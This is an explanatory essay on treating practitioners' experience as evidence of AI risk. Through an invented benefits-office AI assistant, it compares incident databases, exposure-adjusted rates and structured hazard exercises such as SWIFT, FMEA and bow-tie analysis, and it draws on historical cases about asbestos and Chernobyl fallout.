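# Practitioners' experience as evidence of AI risk when research is sparse

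## What is practitioner evidence, and why is it used to explore AI risks?

Practitioner evidence is what people report about an AI system's risks from their experience of building, deploying or using it at work. They may have seen a failure, heard about it from a colleague, or inferred it from their knowledge of the work. Organisations use these reports when they have to judge a system before anyone has measured how it fails.

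Suppose a manager at a city benefits office is deciding whether caseworkers may use an AI tool that reads claimants' letters and drafts eligibility decisions. The vendor has scores from general reading tests, but nobody has studied how the tool fails on this city's forms when caseworkers with heavy workloads use it. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) mentions eligibility tools that misclassified vulnerable people and so denied or delayed their benefits. Those cases involved other tools in other offices, so they don't show how often this one would fail. The manager can, however, ask two caseworkers who tried the tool for a month and the engineer who connected it to the case files.

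All three are practitioners. A practitioner builds, deploys or works with an AI system as part of a job, whereas a researcher studies its risks. A hazard is something that could cause harm. *Steps needed to manage risk*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, uses the word the same way. If the tool tends to skip the second page of a scanned letter, that tendency is a hazard. A risk is a possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity. In this case, it is the chance that a family loses a month's rent money. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

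Risk identification means listing what could go wrong before judging how likely or severe it is. HSE puts the steps in that order and suggests finding hazards by checking old accident records and asking workers. An office with a new AI tool has no accident records for it, so it has to start with the workers.

Systematic evidence comes from a fixed method that others can check, such as running a trial, measuring a failure rate, conducting an audit, or counting incidents when the exposure is known. Exposure is the number of uses or amount of time in which a failure could have occurred and been noticed.

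### Four claims in one complaint

One of the caseworkers comes back from the trial month and calls the tool dangerous because it skips second pages. The complaint may contain four claims: that the failure can happen, how it happens, how often, and how much it matters. The caseworker could easily be right about some of these claims and wrong about others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division, in which risk models first map the pathway from hazard to harm and then estimate its likelihood and severity.

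One case is enough to show that a failure can happen, if it is well documented. Suppose a caseworker reports that an AI drafting tool ignored the second page of a letter. Someone needs to have kept the letter and the draft, and to be able to rule out that the scanner lost the page. If the caseworker only suspects the problem, an engineer can test the tool on a few two-page letters. A month without failures is much weaker evidence that the tool doesn't have the problem, since the letters that cause it may not have arrived yet.

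A claim about how the failure happens needs evidence of cause. The engineer can rerun the same letter with the pages swapped, or with a cleaner scan, changing one thing at a time. Outsiders usually have to work from descriptions. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues asked whether each workplace incident could still have occurred if the AI had behaved as workers in that job preferred. They attributed 83% of the incidents they analysed to a mismatch between the AI's behaviour and those preferences. That is the right sort of question to ask about cause, but a language model answered it from news stories, so the figure depends on what journalists chose to report.

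To estimate how often a failure happens, the caseworker needs a denominator. Four skipped pages in 50 letters is a failure rate of 8%, while four in 2,000 is 0.2%. If the caseworkers compared only 100 of those 2,000 drafts with the original letters, the denominator is 100 and the best estimate is 4%, assuming they picked the 100 without regard to which looked suspicious. People rarely remember these numbers. Jackson and colleagues report that even experts struggle to give informed estimates when they have no earlier data to calibrate on.

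How much the failure matters depends partly on facts the caseworker may never learn, such as whether the family found the rent elsewhere. It also depends on values, because a failure rate can't be used to decide whether a week's delay for 300 claimants is worse than an eviction for one. At a 2024 National Academies workshop, Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society argued that power can determine how much risk counts as acceptable and who bears it (*Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025).

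### Practitioners, risk specialists and affected people

AI risk specialists study AI's dangers across many systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, surveyed a panel of 272 such experts over several rounds. Of these, 99% had worked on AI risk for at least two years and 85% had produced three or more substantive works. Among those with a listed employer, about 69% worked for universities or other research organisations and 4% for frontier AI companies. These specialists know the literature on eligibility algorithms, but they probably don't know how staff handle a handwritten letter late on a Friday afternoon.

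The word "practitioner" is used in different ways, which can mislead. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 42 people they call AI risk and safety practitioners, many of whom were consultants, auditors and researchers who specialize in risk.

People affected by an AI system may never use it. New York City deployed a chatbot to explain the law to businesses, and Nguyen told the National Academies workshop that its wrong answers put employees and renters at risk of rights violations. To complain, a renter would have had to know which law the landlord was breaking. City staff who saw the chatbot running smoothly would not necessarily have heard about such violations.

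One person can belong to all three groups. A caseworker might use the tool, research AI failures for a part-time doctorate, and have their performance measured against targets using the tool's logs. The technology workers in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) drew on professional and lay experience as users, as developers and as people with a stake in systems they did not use, and different hazards stood out to them in each role. So it helps to know which role someone is speaking from, which may not be clear from their job title.

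### What the incident record contains

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds robust empirical evidence for some AI risks, including harms from AI-generated media, but calls the evidence base as a whole uneven. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) draws on the same report to point out that several harms are clearly occurring, while data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Tests before release do not fill this gap. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards agency NIST, note that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for real-world use, and that methods for monitoring systems after release are still immature.

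That leaves incident databases, which collect reports of harms and failures. The two best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which takes submissions from volunteers, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news stories automatically. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, runs the monitor. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. The monitor also held 5,312 "hazards", which the OECD defines as events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

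Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, tested whether a policymaker could use these two databases to learn how AI affects workers. Ledford searched the OECD monitor for US incidents from January 2023 to August 2024 that listed "workers" as the affected group, and found 600, based on 6,744 news reports. The monitor marked 35% of these as future threats, meaning harm that had not yet happened, compared with 25% across the whole database. The "workers" label also covered both people whose jobs AI was changing and people who build AI.

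The AIID had no such filter. Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents, searched the news reports for seven terms such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death", and found matches in about 126 incidents. Ledford then reviewed these by hand and kept the 57 in which AI had already contributed to harms or risks for workers in the workplace. The search terms were a poor guide to which incidents would qualify. All six that matched "scheduling" did, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" did. Ledford also excluded the administration of social benefits because it falls outside the workplace, so a claimant wrongly refused by the benefits office's tool would not be among the 57.

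The counts of 600 and 57 can't be compared directly as measures of harm, because the two sets cover different places and periods and only one includes threats. Ledford's main finding is that both databases depend on news reports. The worker incidents in the OECD monitor cluster in arts and entertainment, a sector whose strikes over AI the press covered heavily, but press coverage does not necessarily match the number of workers exposed. News reports can also describe the same event differently. After Amazon's experimental hiring algorithm discriminated against women, some reports blamed sexist training data while others described the software as outperforming human judgement. Ledford had no independent measure of harm by sector, so it is reasonable to infer that the data are skewed towards entertainment, but the skew has not been measured. Ledford concludes that the databases could not support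 policy to protect workers.

A later count shows how much the share of incidents classed as workplace incidents depends on the definition. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used a language model to identify which of the 1,256 AIID incidents up to November 2025 occurred at work. It identified 286, or 23%, whereas Ledford, who asked a stricter question, had kept 8%. They checked the model against two human readers on 100 incidents, and after they revised its instructions it reached 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They revised and rechecked on the same 100 incidents, so that figure probably overstates how well the model agrees with human readers. Even the looser definition yields fewer than 300 workplace incidents across all occupations in about twelve years.

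### Why a count is not a rate

Mengesha and colleagues explain what goes wrong when someone reads a trend off such a database. The number of recorded incidents is, in effect, a product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

A rise in the total may come from any of the three. Their worked example concerns US users who raise suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. The AIID held two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025, which alone would suggest that these conversations were becoming less safe. Using OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, the researchers estimated that such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. These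 figures are rough and assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. In the researchers' own simulation, the conclusion that use was growing while harm per use fell had only a 59% probability.

The researchers hope that comparing one period with the next will cancel out reporting biases. This works if the biases stay constant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, gives reasons to think they don't: more incidents enter the AIID when AI attracts public attention, and fewer may enter as failures become routine and journalists lose interest. Some groups also get more attention than others in every period. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, lists among its limitations that the databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

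The entries also give an engineer little information about causes. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), they mostly contain high-level information, enough to sort incidents into broad types. Companies have more detail, and laws in the EU and California now require some of them to report serious incidents to the authorities, but neither law requires anyone to publish the reports. If the benefits office searches for its tool and finds nothing, it has learned very little about the tool's risks.

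### Gradual harms

According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm must pass six filters to enter a public database. It must be detectable; someone must recognise AI as the cause; a record must exist and survive; the record must reach a person who reports it; the database must pick up the report; and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. The losses multiply, so if each filter let through half of the harms that reached it (an invented figure), one in 64 would enter the database.

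Sudden, shocking harms are more likely to be recorded, and gradual ones less likely. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told the National Academies workshop about a call centre that automated its easy calls to save effort. Staff had used those calls to catch their breath, and now they took only hard ones. Their stress and anxiety rose, although the system was working as specified and never failed on any particular day. An employee who felt worse in March than in January might well blame the season or a new manager. Personnel files would show sick leave and resignations, with no mention of AI. Anyone who did complain would have no event to describe to a journalist, and the AIID's definition of an incident requires a "harm or near harm event". Banks also pointed out that rewarding people for being accident-free can lead them to stop reporting accidents.

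The same thing happens outside the workplace. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children and concluded that its sources probably under-count dependency, subtle persuasion and lasting emotional trouble, because these harms rarely produce a discrete event to report. Every account came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none came from a child.

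Someone who works alongside an AI system is better placed to notice slow changes. A call-centre agent can tell a manager in the third week that the breaks have gone, long before there is anything to report to a database, and a caseworker can mention that colleagues have stopped opening the original letters. Such remarks don't establish how common a problem is or what caused it, but they can identify a possible harm while it is still easy to investigate. For an office that has to decide this month, they may be the only evidence about its own tool. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of the risks of AI agents at work, notes that lists of risks compiled from the literature are limited by the scope of past research, while lists compiled by asking people depend on who those people are and what they have experienced.

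## How does a structured exercise turn experience into a list of risks?

In a structured exercise, a facilitator takes participants through fixed steps or prompts to identify risks. Someone first sets the scope, maps the work and chooses the participants. The participants then write down what they know, respond to prompts and merge duplicates, while a recorder documents the results. By contrast, a remark made in a corridor may never reach the manager, or may arrive without the details needed to check it.

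In this invented example, twelve caseworkers at the benefits office start using an AI assistant on 14 September 2026. The assistant reads claimants' documents and drafts decision letters, and each caseworker handles about 40 drafts a week. On 5 October the vendor replaces version 2.3 with version 2.4. The manager arranges a session for 26 October, after six weeks of use.

### Scope and the map of the work

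The manager defines the scope as "errors in decision letters, from the scanner to the post". The map has five steps: a clerk scans the documents, the assistant reads them, the assistant drafts a letter, a caseworker checks the draft, and the office posts it. This preparation has already excluded some risks, such as a claimant being unable to understand a correct letter or a caseworker slowly forgetting the rules.

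*The Basics of Healthcare Failure Mode & Effect Analysis*, a guide for American veterans' hospitals from the VA National Center for Patient Safety, includes a form with the scope in step 1 and the names of the team in step 2. Whoever fills in a form like this sets the scope before the team exists.

In *Does the process map influence the outcome of quality improvement work?*, Colligan, Anderson and colleagues (2010) tested whether diagrams of a clinic's work affect which problems its staff report. At the London service they studied, pharmacists adjust patients' doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The researchers first asked five pharmacists and two administrators about safety and quality problems without showing them a diagram. Difficulties in coordinating with family doctors, hospitals and other services came up six times. The staff then circled their concerns on two diagrams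 of the clinic's work. Neither diagram showed that coordination, and none of the concerns they circled were about it.

The layout of the diagram also affected which concerns the staff identified. They circled eight concerns, all in clinical work, on a flow diagram that showed tasks in order. They circled eleven, four of them in administration, on a diagram that arranged the same work by goal. Only one person circled the same part of the process on both. Diagrams can also help people recall problems. One participant who had named none in the open interview marked two on the goal diagram.

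With seven participants, the exact counts mean little. The staff had also just described the coordination problems aloud, so they may have seen no need to repeat them. A later study makes that explanation less likely. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues gave the same goal diagram to ten people from the service who had not taken part in the earlier research, and ran two workshops. Both workshops largely missed communication with other services, particularly family doctors, which investigations of past incidents had already identified as a key problem. One group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" the question because it didn't fit the steps, and it never reached the final list.

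Potts and colleagues advise teams to write down issues that fall outside the scope and review them regularly, in case the scope needs to change. The benefits office can keep these issues on a separate sheet of paper. The facilitator can also ask participants an open question before showing them the map, and can have a few caseworkers correct the map before the exercise. In Colligan and colleagues' study, two pharmacists pointed out a missing step that reflected how one clinic location worked. Published projects seldom report such a check. *Process mapping in clinical healthcare settings in low-income and lower-middle-income countries*, a review of earlier studies, found that only six of them (23%) had asked local healthcare workers to validate the final map.

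### Participants and individual notes

The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, *SWIFT*, recommends a team of four to eight people, including the leader and a recorder. The office chooses five caseworkers, the engineer who connected the assistant to the case files, a facilitator from another department and a recorder. The other seven caseworkers send in notes, since the guidance lets the leader collect questions in advance from experts who can't attend.

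Before any discussion, the participants write alone for ten minutes. On each note, they describe one problem and say whether they saw it, heard about it or are imagining it. If the discussion came first, a new caseworker might leave out a complaint about the assistant after hearing a senior colleague praise it. Several people might also write down the same vivid story, as though each had come across it separately.

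Data Hazards' *Workshop Structure*, a format for discussing the possible harms of data projects, includes a similar step. The audience hears about a project and may ask only factual questions. Each person then spends five minutes filling in a form about which hazards apply, discusses the project for 20 minutes and fills in the form again. An organiser can compare the two forms to see which concerns people had before the discussion and which they picked up during it.

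### SWIFT applied to three steps

SWIFT, the Structured What If Technique, began in the chemical industry as a quicker alternative to examining a plant item by item. The team takes a larger part of the work and asks what would happen if something went wrong there. One step on Potts and colleagues' map was obtaining the list of patients for a clinic. The facilitators asked, "What if the patient list was not obtained?" and then what the effects would be.

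In the Ministry of Defence's version, the leader names a category of problem, such as human error or equipment failure. The team then asks as many questions as it can before answering any of them, because stopping to answer can make people forget the next question. The recorder reads each question back, and the team works out the consequences, considers the existing safeguards and makes a recommendation if they seem inadequate. The leader consults a prepared checklist only after the ideas run out, so that people don't rely on it instead of thinking. One passage in the guidance tells the leader to circulate this checklist to participants for review beforehand, but another says not to hand it out.

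The ministry's categories suit ships; "loss of integrity", for example, means a damaged hull. *Structured What-If Technique as a Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), a blog post on quality management, lists prompts that work better in an office, including "wrong person", "wrong information", "wrong time" and "failure of detection". The facilitator at the benefits office applies these to three of the five steps and gets the following entries.

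| Step | What if… | Consequences | Existing safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant reads the documents | it skips the second page of a scanned letter? | The decision ignores evidence; a family may lose a month's rent money | Caseworkers should open the original | Show the number of pages read beside each draft |
| Assistant reads the documents | it takes details from another person's file? | Wrongful refusal; a stranger's income appears in the letter | Caseworkers check the name | Block the draft if the claim numbers differ |
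| Assistant drafts the letter | it gives the wrong appeal deadline? | The claimant appeals too late | None | Insert the deadline from the case system |
| Assistant drafts the letter | it applies last year's income limit? | The office refuses eligible claimants in January | The engineer updates the limits | Test the assistant on ten old cases before the limits change |
| Caseworker checks the draft | the caseworker approves it without opening the original? | Earlier errors reach claimants | A supervisor rereads one letter in 20 | Log whether the caseworker opened the original |
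| Caseworker checks the draft | the office posts the version from before the caseworker's corrections? | The claimant acts on a wrong decision | None | Delete the old version on approval |

The "what if" questions call mainly for imagination, although people often base them on things that have happened. Filling in the safeguards column takes memory, because the office's instructions may require every caseworker to open the original letter, but only someone who has worked through a backlog knows whether people do. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that SWIFT relies entirely on the participants' knowledge, and that oversights are hard to detect afterwards because a reviewer has no formal structure to check the results against.

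### Brainstorming, FMEA, the Futures Wheel and bow-tie analysis

Free brainstorming is the simplest alternative. In Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, some teams started with a blank canvas and wrote down any effects of an AI system they could think of. They marked each effect as positive, negative or neutral, grouped the effects, and proposed ways to reduce the risks. Participants can draw on memory or imagination, but nothing prompts them to consider parts of the work that don't come to mind. Govers and colleagues also note that people have to wait while others speak and may hold back ideas for fear of being judged.

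Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) breaks the work into smaller parts than SWIFT does. PSNet's patient safety primer *Detection of Safety Hazards* (2019) explains that a team lists every step of a process and the ways each can go wrong, called failure modes. The team then estimates how likely each failure is, how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm, and how serious its effects would be. It combines these estimates into one index to rank the steps, but independent groups can score the same process very differently.

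HFMEA, the healthcare version, rates failures by severity and probability. The VHA National Center for Patient Safety tells teams to number every failure mode, so 3e(4) is the fourth way sub-step e of step 3 can fail. In Potts and colleagues' workshop, participants scored likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain) and severity from 1 (none) to 5 (catastrophic). A grid converted each pair of scores into a colour from green to red. For failures in the two most serious colours, the team used a decision tree to decide whether to analyse causes and remedies.

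At the benefits office, an FMEA team would split "the assistant reads the documents" into opening the file, converting the scan to text, identifying the claimant and extracting the income. It would then ask how each step could fail. The conversion could skip a page, misread handwriting or lose a decimal point. These questions help people remember small failures they might otherwise not mention. Scoring the failures from memory is much harder, because few caseworkers know how many drafts they have checked. FMEA also does little to help people imagine risks other than the failure of individual steps. It would probably miss the harm to staff at the call centre that automated its easy calls, because every step there worked.

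These exercises take time. Potts and colleagues allowed six hours for HFMEA and two for SWIFT. Card, Ward and Clarkson (2012), in *Beyond FMEA*, suggest that a team can use SWIFT first and save the more detailed method for where it is most useful.

A group can use the Futures Wheel to look further ahead, to the indirect consequences of a change. Jerome Glenn, who invented it in 1971, describes it in *The Futures Wheel* (2021) as a kind of structured brainstorming. A facilitator writes a change in the middle of a sheet of paper, and the group adds its direct consequences in a ring around it. The group then temporarily ignores the original change and asks what each of those consequences would lead to. The answers form a second ring. Bengston (2015), in *The Futures Wheel*, recommends finishing each ring before starting the next and usually stopping at three.

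If the office put "caseworkers send AI-drafted letters" in the middle, one direct consequence might be that new staff write few letters themselves. They might then never learn the benefit rules thoroughly, and a year later the assistant might apply an old rule without anyone noticing. Staff can draw on experience here only by analogy, perhaps from a caseworker who saw something similar happen when the office bought its previous software. They have to imagine the rest, and each ring depends on the one before it. The possibilities also multiply quickly. In Bengston's example about ageing forests, five direct consequences led to 26 in the second ring and 122 in the third. Both Glenn and Bengston warn against treating these possibilities as predictions.

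The two guides differ on which ideas to admit. Bengston wants even unlikely consequences on the wheel. Glenn also describes a stricter option, the "rule of unanimity", under which a consequence goes on only if everyone finds it plausible. Govers and colleagues used this rule in their AI version. It keeps out wild speculation, but it lets one participant veto a consequence that a colleague has seen happen. If the session is meant to collect practitioners' experience, the facilitator should apply the rule only to imagined consequences.

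Bow-tie analysis examines one event in detail. The diagram has this "top event" in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. *Bow Tie Methodology*, guidance from Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, defines the top event as the moment when people lose control but can still prevent harm. According to *Bow-tie analysis* (2019), a summary from Hamburg University of Technology, the earliest diagrams seem to date from a chemical-industry course in Australia in 1979, and Shell adopted the method in the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster.

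For the office, the top event could be that a caseworker approves a letter that ignores part of the evidence. On the left, one cause is that the assistant skips a page. Preventative controls, such as comparing the draft with the original, sit between the cause and the event. On the right, recovery controls include a supervisor's check before posting and a quick way for claimants to report mistakes. If those fail, the consequence is that a claimant is wrongly refused and loses a month's rent money.

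DASA doesn't count the failure of a control as a cause, so the caseworker who approves a draft without opening the original doesn't appear among the causes on the left. Comparing the draft with the original is a control, and the backlog that leads people to skip it is a "defeating factor", meaning something that makes a control less effective. DASA also requires controls to be independent of the problem they address. Asking the same assistant to check its own draft wouldn't meet this requirement, because it might skip the same page again.

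In a bow-tie session, caseworkers draw on memory mostly for the left side of the diagram and the controls, where they can say what has gone wrong and which checks people skip. They have to imagine much of the right side, since they seldom find out what happens to a family after a refusal. The diagram also doesn't show whether the controls are good enough, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* lists among the method's disadvantages.

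### Merging duplicates

By the end of the session, the office has about 40 notes, many of which overlap. *Introduction to the Futures Wheel*, a guide from the United Nations Development Programme, recommends writing everything down first and then grouping similar items with the participants. This order lets the people who wrote the notes explain what they meant while they are still in the room.

People often disagree about whether two descriptions refer to the same risk. Two of the researchers in Potts and colleagues' study independently matched the risks from the SWIFT workshop with those from the HFMEA workshop. Their agreement was only 0.48, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then added a category for partial matches and discussed their differences until they agreed. For example, one workshop listed "Patient is unaware of invite" as a single risk,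 while the other had separate entries for invitations from the hospital and from the community clinic. The researchers also had to decide how far a patient's transport needs overlapped with "special requirements", a broader entry that included them.

The length of a list depends partly on how finely someone divides the risks. Merging entries can also remove the detail needed to test for a risk. Suppose three caseworkers write that the assistant "skips page two", "ignores attachments" and "missed the rent increase". These could be one fault or three. If the recorder combines them as "reading errors", the engineer no longer knows what to test. It is safer to group the notes under a heading and keep the original wording of each.

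### A record that keeps the sources apart

The log sheet in the Ministry of Defence's guidance has columns for the question, its consequences, the safeguards and any recommendation, but no column for how the team knows about the risk. The guidance's sample sheet, about transferring fuel between ships, includes the risk that a pump casing fails in cold weather. The fact that cast-iron pumps have cracked this way appears only in the recommendation. Another entry is that an operator connects the hose to the wrong tank, and a reader can't tell whether anyone on the team has ever seen this happen.

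The benefits office keeps a second table alongside its SWIFT entries, which includes the date and the AI tool's version because suppliers can change the tool while people are using it. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists "version drift" among fifteen failure modes of applications built on language models.

| Risk | Seen, heard or imagined | Date | Tool version | Approximate number of uses |
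|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant skips a second page | Seen: caseworker A, three times, copies kept | 16–30 September | 2.3 | 120 drafts, 40 compared with originals |
| Assistant skips a second page | Looked for but not seen: caseworker A | 5–23 October | 2.4 | 120 drafts, 40 compared with originals |
| Assistant uses another person's file | Imagined: engineer, because the assistant searches a shared folder by surname | 26 October | 2.4 | Nobody has looked |
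| Letter gives the wrong appeal deadline | Heard: caseworker B, from a colleague in another office | Early October | Unknown | Unknown |
| Assistant applies last year's income limit | Imagined: caseworker C | 26 October | 2.4 | None yet; limits change on 1 January |
| Caseworker approves a draft without opening the original | Seen: caseworker D, in own work | 5–23 October | 2.4 | About 60 of 120 drafts |
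| Office posts the uncorrected version | Heard: caseworker E, from a claimant by phone | 14 October | 2.4 | One call; letter not yet traced |

If the office put all six risks in a single list, they would look equally well supported. The manager might spend money on preventing mixed-up files, which nobody has seen happen, before fixing the habit of approving drafts unread, which one caseworker admits to doing about half the time. Or the manager might learn that some entries are guesses and dismiss the whole list. The imagined entries still deserve attention. The engineer, for example, has a specific reason to worry about the shared folder and could test it in an afternoon with two claimants who have the same surname.

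A single list would also hide where a story came from. If two colleagues heard about caseworker A's skipped pages and wrote notes about them, a tally would show three reports, even though all three depend on one person's observations. A recorder who asks "who told you?" can trace the reports back to A and count them once.

Combining results from different versions can also hide a change between them. A found three skipped pages in 40 comparisons before the update and none in 40 afterwards. The combined figure would be three in 80, or just under 4%, which may not describe either version. The separate figures suggest that the update helped, but the evidence is weak, because if the update had changed nothing, all three failures would still have fallen among the first 40 comparisons about one time in eight.

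The twelve caseworkers have handled nearly 2,900 drafts between them, but no draft has used the new income limit yet because it starts in January.

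## What do practitioners know about risk that researchers miss?

In the benefits office's log, caseworker D admits to approving about half of the drafts without opening the original letters. A researcher who relied on the office's written procedure would assume that every caseworker opens them. The researcher could measure how often caseworkers skip this check, probably more accurately than D can, but would first need a reason to look. The best argument for practitioner evidence is that people who do the work often know about problems that nobody has thought to measure.

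### What people learn on the job

People who do a job learn workarounds that can hide a tool's failures from everyone else. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues describe earlier research on "patchwork", the extra work people do to close the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it does. Suppose the assistant scrambles the columns in bank statements and one caseworker always retypes them. The letters go out correct, so counting errors in posted letters would make the tool look reliable as long as that caseworker was there to fix them.

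Practitioners also see more of the rare cases. Suppose one letter in 2,000 comes from a claimant with two tenancies, and the assistant always gets these wrong. A researcher who tests it on 500 randomly chosen letters has about a 78% chance of seeing none of them. The twelve caseworkers together handle about 25,000 drafts a year, so they would see about twelve of these letters. They are also more likely to notice the mistake, because they know the rule about second tenancies.

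Some errors are discovered only after an output has left the system. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 local authorities about AI tools that transcribe their conversations. Almost all said the tools brought meaningful benefits, but the study also found risks of bias and invented content. According to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*, the authorities' own evaluations had focused on efficiency rather than on the people receiving care. A social worker who visits the same family again may discover that the notes contain something nobody said, which an evaluation of time saved would not detect.

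But a social worker who reads AI-generated care summaries one at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern across hundreds of them. Researchers found one by comparing summaries for men and women. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports that the summaries were more likely to omit women's needs, or describe them in less serious terms, than similar needs in men.

Near misses are the hardest to find in records, because someone caught the error and there was no harm to report. Suspected harms often go unreported too, even in medicine, which has formal systems for reporting them. In *Recognition and reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions by surveyed healthcare professionals*, a survey in Uganda, 262 health workers said they had suspected a harmful reaction to a medicine in the past month, but only 92 of them (35%) said they had reported any in the past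 year. These answers depend on memory, but they suggest that most of these workers had recently noticed a possible harm that they had not reported.

### Asbestos dust in British factories

Lucy Deane was one of the first women to inspect British factories. In 1898 she and her superior, Adelaide Anderson, visited an asbestos works where people sifted and carded the mineral by hand, without ventilation. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles, and Deane reported that their effects on workers' health were "injurious, as might have been expected".

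Deane inspected the work rather than doing it, but the following year one of the workers gave a more direct account to Montague Murray, a London doctor who was treating him for lung disease. Gee and Greenberg report in *Asbestos* that the man, who was 33, had spent ten years in the carding room. He told Murray that of the ten people working there when he started, only he was still alive. Murray repeated this to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906, adding that he had only the man's word for it and that he had heard factories now took considerable trouble to keep the dust down. Nobody checked what had happened to the other nine, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

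Officials had some reasons to think the problem was small. A later medical inspector, Edward Merewether, listed several: the industry employed few people, the disease developed slowly, doctors easily confused it with tuberculosis, and sick workers left, so inspectors no longer saw them. In 1917 the Factory Inspectorate looked into asbestos again and found no further evidence against it.

Merewether's own survey, published with a colleague in 1930, finally supplied numbers. He examined 363 asbestos workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter. None of those with less than four years in the job had it, but 66% of those with twenty or more did. The true figures were probably higher, since he examined only people still well enough to work. Britain introduced dust regulations in 1931, 33 years after Deane's report. Researchers later established that asbestos also causes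 cancer, which Deane had not predicted. Asbestos-related diseases still kill about 5,000 people a year in Great Britain, according to *Asbestos-related disease statistics in Great Britain, 2026* (2026).

Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, argues that historians have told this story with too much hindsight. The inspectors' 1898 report discussed asbestos as one of four dusty trades. Anderson's discussion of it the following year took up less than six lines in a 536-page volume, and leading books on occupational disease didn't mention asbestos. Bartrip also attributes to Anderson's section of the report a sentence that Gee and Greenberg attribute to Deane. The warning was less prominent in the original volume than it seems when a historian quotes it alone. This is a good defence of officials who had many other hazards to worry about, but a weaker defence of the 1906 inquiry, which had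 heard a specific claim about nine deaths in one room and could have sent someone to the factory to ask about them.

Experience in the same factories also produced false reassurance. Deane observed that every unhealthy industry has some "old workers" who appear to thrive in it. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union adviser, workers pointed to retired colleagues who still came to the annual pensioners' party. The colleagues whose cases would have changed their minds were too ill to attend or had died. Deane knew that statistics comparing deaths among different groups of workers would settle the question, but thought they were practically unobtainable for any single factory.

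### Sheep farming in Cumbria after Chernobyl

In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. British officials first said there would be no effects. On 20 June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and expected the ban to last three weeks. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains that they expected a short ban because a lamb gets rid of half its caesium about every twelve days, and scientists believed that caesium in the soil would not get into new grass.

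That belief came from research on lowland clay, which binds caesium. The hills have acid, peaty soil, where plants still take up caesium through their roots, so the sheep kept eating it. The government lifted the last restrictions on 1 June 2012, after 26 years.

The sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues interviewed farmers in the restricted areas. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* gives two examples of advice or research that failed because scientists didn't know how hill farming worked. Scientists told farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but the farmers knew there was very little valley grass, and one said it would "be reduced to a desert in days". The scientists also spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on several plots and fenced sheep in to compare the plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition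 behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

Farmers could also see how the official measurements were made. One told Wynne's team about a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, but only three failed when the inspector tested them again. The farmer explained that someone has to hold the counter against the sheep, and they jump about. Anyone who saw only the final figures would have had no reason to suspect that retesting could change the result so much.

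The farmers did not, however, correct the mistake about the soil. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known about it and that the government had ignored their warnings. If so, officials had failed to listen to other scientists as well as farmers.

The farmers' suspicions about the source of the caesium are harder to judge. Many thought it came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex on the nearby coast, where a fire in 1957 had released radioactivity and the authorities had concealed much of what happened. Scientists said the mixture of two forms of caesium pointed to Chernobyl. The ratio of the longer-lived form to the shorter-lived one was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in typical Sellafield material. The scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium they had measured came from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including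 nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were right to doubt that Chernobyl was the only source, but the admission doesn't show that Sellafield's routine discharges had contaminated the hills, as some farmers believed.

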